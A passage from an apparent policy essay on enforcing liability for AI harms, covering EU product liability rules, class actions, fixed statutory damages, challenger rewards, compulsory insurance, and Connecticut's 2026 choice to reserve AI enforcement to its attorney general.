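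Even those users face an open question, because the directive says that information is not a product. In 2021, under the old rules, the EU's Court of Justice considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. A reader was injured, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product. A company could argue that its chatbot's bad advice is also just information. Families could reasonably reply that they are complaining about how the software behaves, such as safeguards that fail in long conversations.

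The rules apply to products marketed from 9 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", but the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) made the start date one day earlier. Products already on the market by then stay under the old rules unless the company substantially modifies them, and a software update can count as a substantial modification.

Each member state also has to pass its own law. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports their progress as of August.

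| Progress by August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Finished | Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Twelve, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands |
| First steps taken | Seven, including France and Ireland |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain |

More states may have finished since, as several planned to legislate in the autumn. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't enforce the directive directly against a company, although courts should interpret existing national law to fit it where they can. Some national differences will still remain. Finland, for example, won't let companies argue in their defence that a defect was undiscoverable.

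A separate AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and later withdrew, would have helped some people whom the product rules leave out. It covered fault-based claims and, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission officially withdrew proposal for a Directive*, would have let courts request evidence from AI providers and presume causation under certain conditions. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) reports that the directive would have made it easier to sue over discrimination in recruitment.

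The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposal because there was "no foreseeable agreement", as IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration* (2025) reports. It published the formal withdrawal that October, according to EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025).

This leaves a gap where evidence is hardest to get. European equality law makes an employer disprove discrimination once an applicant has facts that suggest it, but the applicant has to find those facts. In 2012 the Court of Justice held that Galina Meister, a rejected software developer, had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, although a court could take the company's refusal to tell her into account. Extending the product rules on disclosure to discrimination claims would be a fairly small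 change that would help people like Meister a lot.

### Make small claims worth bringing

People with small losses can share the cost of a class action, but only if their claims are similar enough. In 2011 the US Supreme Court stopped about 1.5 million women from suing Walmart together over pay and promotion. Thousands of local managers had made the decisions, so there was no common policy for a court to judge. If software makes the decisions, it may count as a common policy, which could make AI discrimination easier to challenge as a group than discrimination by individual managers. This advantage shrinks if each employer uses different settings.

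Many companies' terms also require customers to bring disputes to arbitration one at a time. Another Supreme Court ruling, from 2011, has largely kept states from stopping this, but Congress can, as it did for sexual harassment claims in 2022.

In the European Union, approved bodies such as consumer associations can sue on behalf of consumers to stop an unlawful practice and to win compensation. Lawmakers have added the AI Act to the list of laws these bodies can enforce. The bodies still need money, because the losing side generally pays the winner's costs.

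Combining claims doesn't help if nobody can work out what each claim is worth. In *Lloyd v Google* (2021), a consumer campaigner tried to sue on behalf of more than four million iPhone users whose browsing Google had secretly tracked. The UK Supreme Court stopped the case because the court would have had to establish each user's loss separately.

Illinois avoids this problem by setting the damages in advance. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their fingerprints or face scans. Anyone whose rights a company violates can claim $1,000 if it was negligent and $5,000 if it was reckless, without proving any loss. This has made some very small injuries worth suing over.

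| Defendant | What it collected | Settlement | Rough amount per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook (2021) | Face scans from users' photos | $650m | At least $345 for each of about 1.6 million claimants |
| BNSF Railway (2024) | Truck drivers' fingerprints | $75m | $1,600, before legal fees |
| White Castle (2024) | Restaurant workers' fingerprints | $9.4m | $970, before legal fees |

The White Castle case showed how fixed damages can go wrong. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court held that a company broke the law every time it scanned someone's finger, not just the first time. A worker who scanned a finger twice a shift for 250 shifts a year would reach 2,500 scans in five years, which at $1,000 each would come to $2.5m. White Castle estimated it could owe more than $17bn to about 9,500 workers.

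In August 2024 Illinois changed the law so that each person can recover damages only once for repeated scans by the same method. Judges then disagreed about whether the change applied to cases already under way. The new rule seems much better, because a company that scanned 10,000 workers without consent could still owe $10m, which is enough to attract a lawyer without bankrupting a restaurant chain. A legislature that wants fixed damages for AI harms should set them per person rather than per output, because an AI system can repeat the same mistake millions of times.

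### Reward whoever goes first

Fixed damages don't help much when most of the benefit of a challenge goes to people outside the case. American drug law deals with this by rewarding the first challenger. Under the Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984, a company can apply to sell a generic copy of a drug and argue that the drug's patents are invalid or don't cover the copy. If the first company to do so brings its copy to market, the FDA generally can't approve other challengers' copies until 180 days after that.

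Suppose a drug with five years left on its patent brings in $1bn a year. Challenging the patent costs $10m and has an even chance of success. If there is no reward for a successful challenger, ten generic makers enter at once, the price falls by 90% and each makes $2m a year. The challenger would then make $10m over the five years if it won, so its expected gain is $5m, which doesn't cover the cost of the case.

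Now suppose the first challenger has no generic competitors for 180 days and sells 70% of prescriptions at 80% of the old price. It takes in about $280m and keeps perhaps $250m after costs. Including later profits, its expected gain is about $130m, so it will sue.

Buyers pay for this reward by saving only $70m in those six months, instead of the $450m they would have saved if all ten makers had entered immediately. But over the five years they pay about $880m if a challenge succeeds, compared with $5bn if nobody brings one. The main drawback is that a prize this large makes a challenge worthwhile even with a 4% chance of success.

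The patent owner can also outbid the reward. In this example it would lose nearly $5bn in sales, so it could pay the challenger $300m to drop the case, and both would be better off. Something like this happened with AndroGel, a testosterone gel made by Solvay. Actavis, then called Watson, was the first to apply to sell a generic copy. In 2006 it agreed to stay off the market until August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay it an estimated $19m to $30m a year for nine years, and also paid two other challengers. The companies said the money was for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors.

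The Federal Trade Commission sued, and in *FTC v. Actavis* (2013) the Supreme Court held, five to three, that such deals can violate competition law, especially if the payment is large and unexplained. It declined to presume them illegal, so courts have to examine each one. Since 2003, drug companies have had to send these agreements to the government, so officials at least get to see them.

For AI, a head start over competitors makes sense as a reward only if the challenge opens up a market. Proving that a rival's hiring software is biased doesn't do that, so a share of the penalty would work better. The federal False Claims Act is a good model. It lets private people sue anyone who defrauds the government, and usually gives them between 15% and 30% of the money recovered. They don't need to have been harmed themselves, because they are suing over the harm to the government. They also can't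 drop a case in exchange for a private payment unless the court and the attorney general consent.

This law already covers a vendor that wins a federal contract by lying about its AI system's safety. A legislature could offer similar rewards for exposing false safety claims made to the public, although challengers who weren't harmed themselves might be able to sue only in state courts.

### Make somebody solvent stand behind the risk

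A challenger gains little from suing a company that has no money. Compulsory insurance can provide the money. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance also makes AI safer only if the insurer's efforts to reduce losses outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages.

Suppose a developer with $1bn in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10bn of harm, and a $3m safeguard would halve that risk.

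| Insurance | Developer's expected saving from the safeguard | Does it buy? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% × $1bn = $0.5m | No |
| Full cover, with a lower premium for safer developers | 0.05% × $10bn = $5m | Yes |
| Full cover, with the same premium for everyone | Nothing | No |

In the last case, insurance makes safety worse, although victims do get paid. Insurers have a mixed record. Trout notes that some have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research, while others have underpriced their policies to win customers or encouraged box-ticking.

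Trout expects insurance to reduce risk most for catastrophic accidents that hurt outsiders. Competition puts too little pressure on developers to avoid these risks, and people tend to misjudge rare disasters. Insurance helps less with small losses, or with accidents that hurt a company's own customers, who can take their business elsewhere.

Trout therefore favours a narrow mandate that would cover only catastrophic risks and encourage a specialist insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it covers. The mandate would also ban pure captives, which are insurers that a company owns to insure itself. A broad mandate that also covered routine accidents would do less good. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in the subject but did not fund the research.

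American nuclear power has had something like this since 1957. Operators must buy $500m of cover for each site and help pay for a serious accident at any reactor, which makes about $16bn available. Each operator therefore has a reason to worry about the others' safety. A similar pool of AI developers would give rivals a reason to challenge each other before any harm occurred, since each would have to help pay for the others' disasters. It might also give them an excuse to agree on weak standards or keep out newcomers, so officials would need to supervise it.

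### Who should be allowed to sue

A legislature also has to decide whether to let private parties enforce any new duties. Goldberg and Hansen argue against this in *Artificial Intelligence, Not Artificial Litigation*, a paper for the Progressive Policy Institute. They fear that lawyers will look for technical breaches that hurt nobody, sue on behalf of thousands of people at once and force companies to settle.

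Their best example is a federal law on unwanted calls and texts, which lets people claim up to $1,500 for each one. Plaintiffs filed 2,788 cases under it in 2024, 67% more than the year before. One jury awarded $925m, though an appeals court later ordered the amount reconsidered. Federal courts are supposed to reject claims without a concrete injury, but state courts don't have to follow that rule.

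Goldberg and Hansen would leave enforcement to officials, who can let a developer fix an honest mistake instead of paying a fine. They also think injured people can already sue under existing law. Other opponents worry that courts will interpret the same duty in conflicting ways, which would be a problem for a developer that sells the same model everywhere. Officials in different states can disagree too, but there are fewer of them than private plaintiffs.

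Supporters of private suits reply that officials lack the staff, and sometimes the will, to enforce the law. Biometric privacy offers a good comparison, because Texas has a law similar to Illinois's, but only its attorney general can enforce it. The Texas law dates from 2009, but the state filed its first suit under it in 2022, against Facebook's owner, Meta. By then Illinois users had won their $650m. In 2024 Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4bn.

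The two settlements were nearly the same per resident, about $51 in Illinois and $47 in Texas. But Texas took longer, and its money went to the state, not to the people whose faces Facebook had scanned. So public enforcement can be as tough as private suits once it starts, but the people affected can do little to start it.

### Connecticut's choice

Connecticut has mostly sided with the opponents. Governor Ned Lamont signed the AI law on 27 May 2026, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill 5 and the New Compliance Frontier for AI in Connecticut* (2026). The law largely reserves enforcement to the state, but the wording varies between sections.

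| Duty | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| Explain the limits of a paid AI subscription | Attorney general only; the text rules out private suits |
| Give companion chatbots a suicide protocol, and stop them claiming to be human | Attorney general only; the text rules out private suits |
| Protect under-18s from harmful or manipulative companion chatbots | Attorney general only, but without an express ban on private suits |
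| Notify job applicants | Attorney general only; the text rules out private suits |
| Mark AI-generated images, audio and video | Attorney general only; the text rules out private suits |
| Limit social media feeds for minors, from 2028 | Private suits also possible |

The last row comes from Wiggin and Dana's *2026 Legislative Session* (2026), which found that Connecticut went from four consumer protection provisions that only the attorney general can enforce to twelve in one session. Seven of the eight new ones concern technology. It is a little strange that a customer who loses money can sue a ticket reseller over a misleading web address, but a family can't sue a companion chatbot company for breaking the rule on suicide protocols. Colorado's SB 26-189 doesn't create a new private right of action either, according to *AI Regulatory Roundup* (2026).

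The restriction still leaves other claims open. A rejected applicant can't sue over a missing notice but can still complain of discrimination, and under the law using AI is no defence. A family could still try an ordinary negligence claim over a death, though the company might argue that the family can't base it on the missing protocol.

The same legislature did let one group of AI victims sue. The Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Establishing a Civil Action* (2026) lets someone harmed by a fake sexual image claim damages from the person who knowingly spread it to hurt them. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $25,000 a day, from a platform that fails to remove the image. The victim's new claim is therefore against an individual, perhaps a classmate, who may have no money.

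The Clean Water Act, a federal pollution law, offers a sensible compromise. People who want to sue a polluter must usually notify officials and the polluter 60 days beforehand, and they can't go ahead if the government is already pursuing the case diligently in court. The court can order the polluter to pay the plaintiffs' legal costs, but any penalties go to the government. Connecticut could use the same procedure for job applicants who don't get their notices. The attorney general would have the first chance to act, and nobody could profit from a technical breach, but officials could no longer block enforcement by doing nothing.

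### What no repair removes

If nobody has tested a model for a dangerous ability, there is nothing to disclose or report, and the European defence for undiscoverable defects may also excuse the developer.

Courts can use presumptions to decide who pays when evidence is missing, but not to find out what happened. Presumptions are tolerable if there is one plausible defendant and the sums are moderate, even though a company will occasionally pay for an injury it didn't cause. They work badly after an attack by someone who could have used any of ten models, because a court has no good reason to presume that a particular developer was responsible.

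Insurance also has limits. The $16bn available for an American nuclear accident would cover 0.16% of a $10tn catastrophe, and no payment can undo the deaths. Regulators therefore still need to screen for weapons and the worst cases of loss of control.
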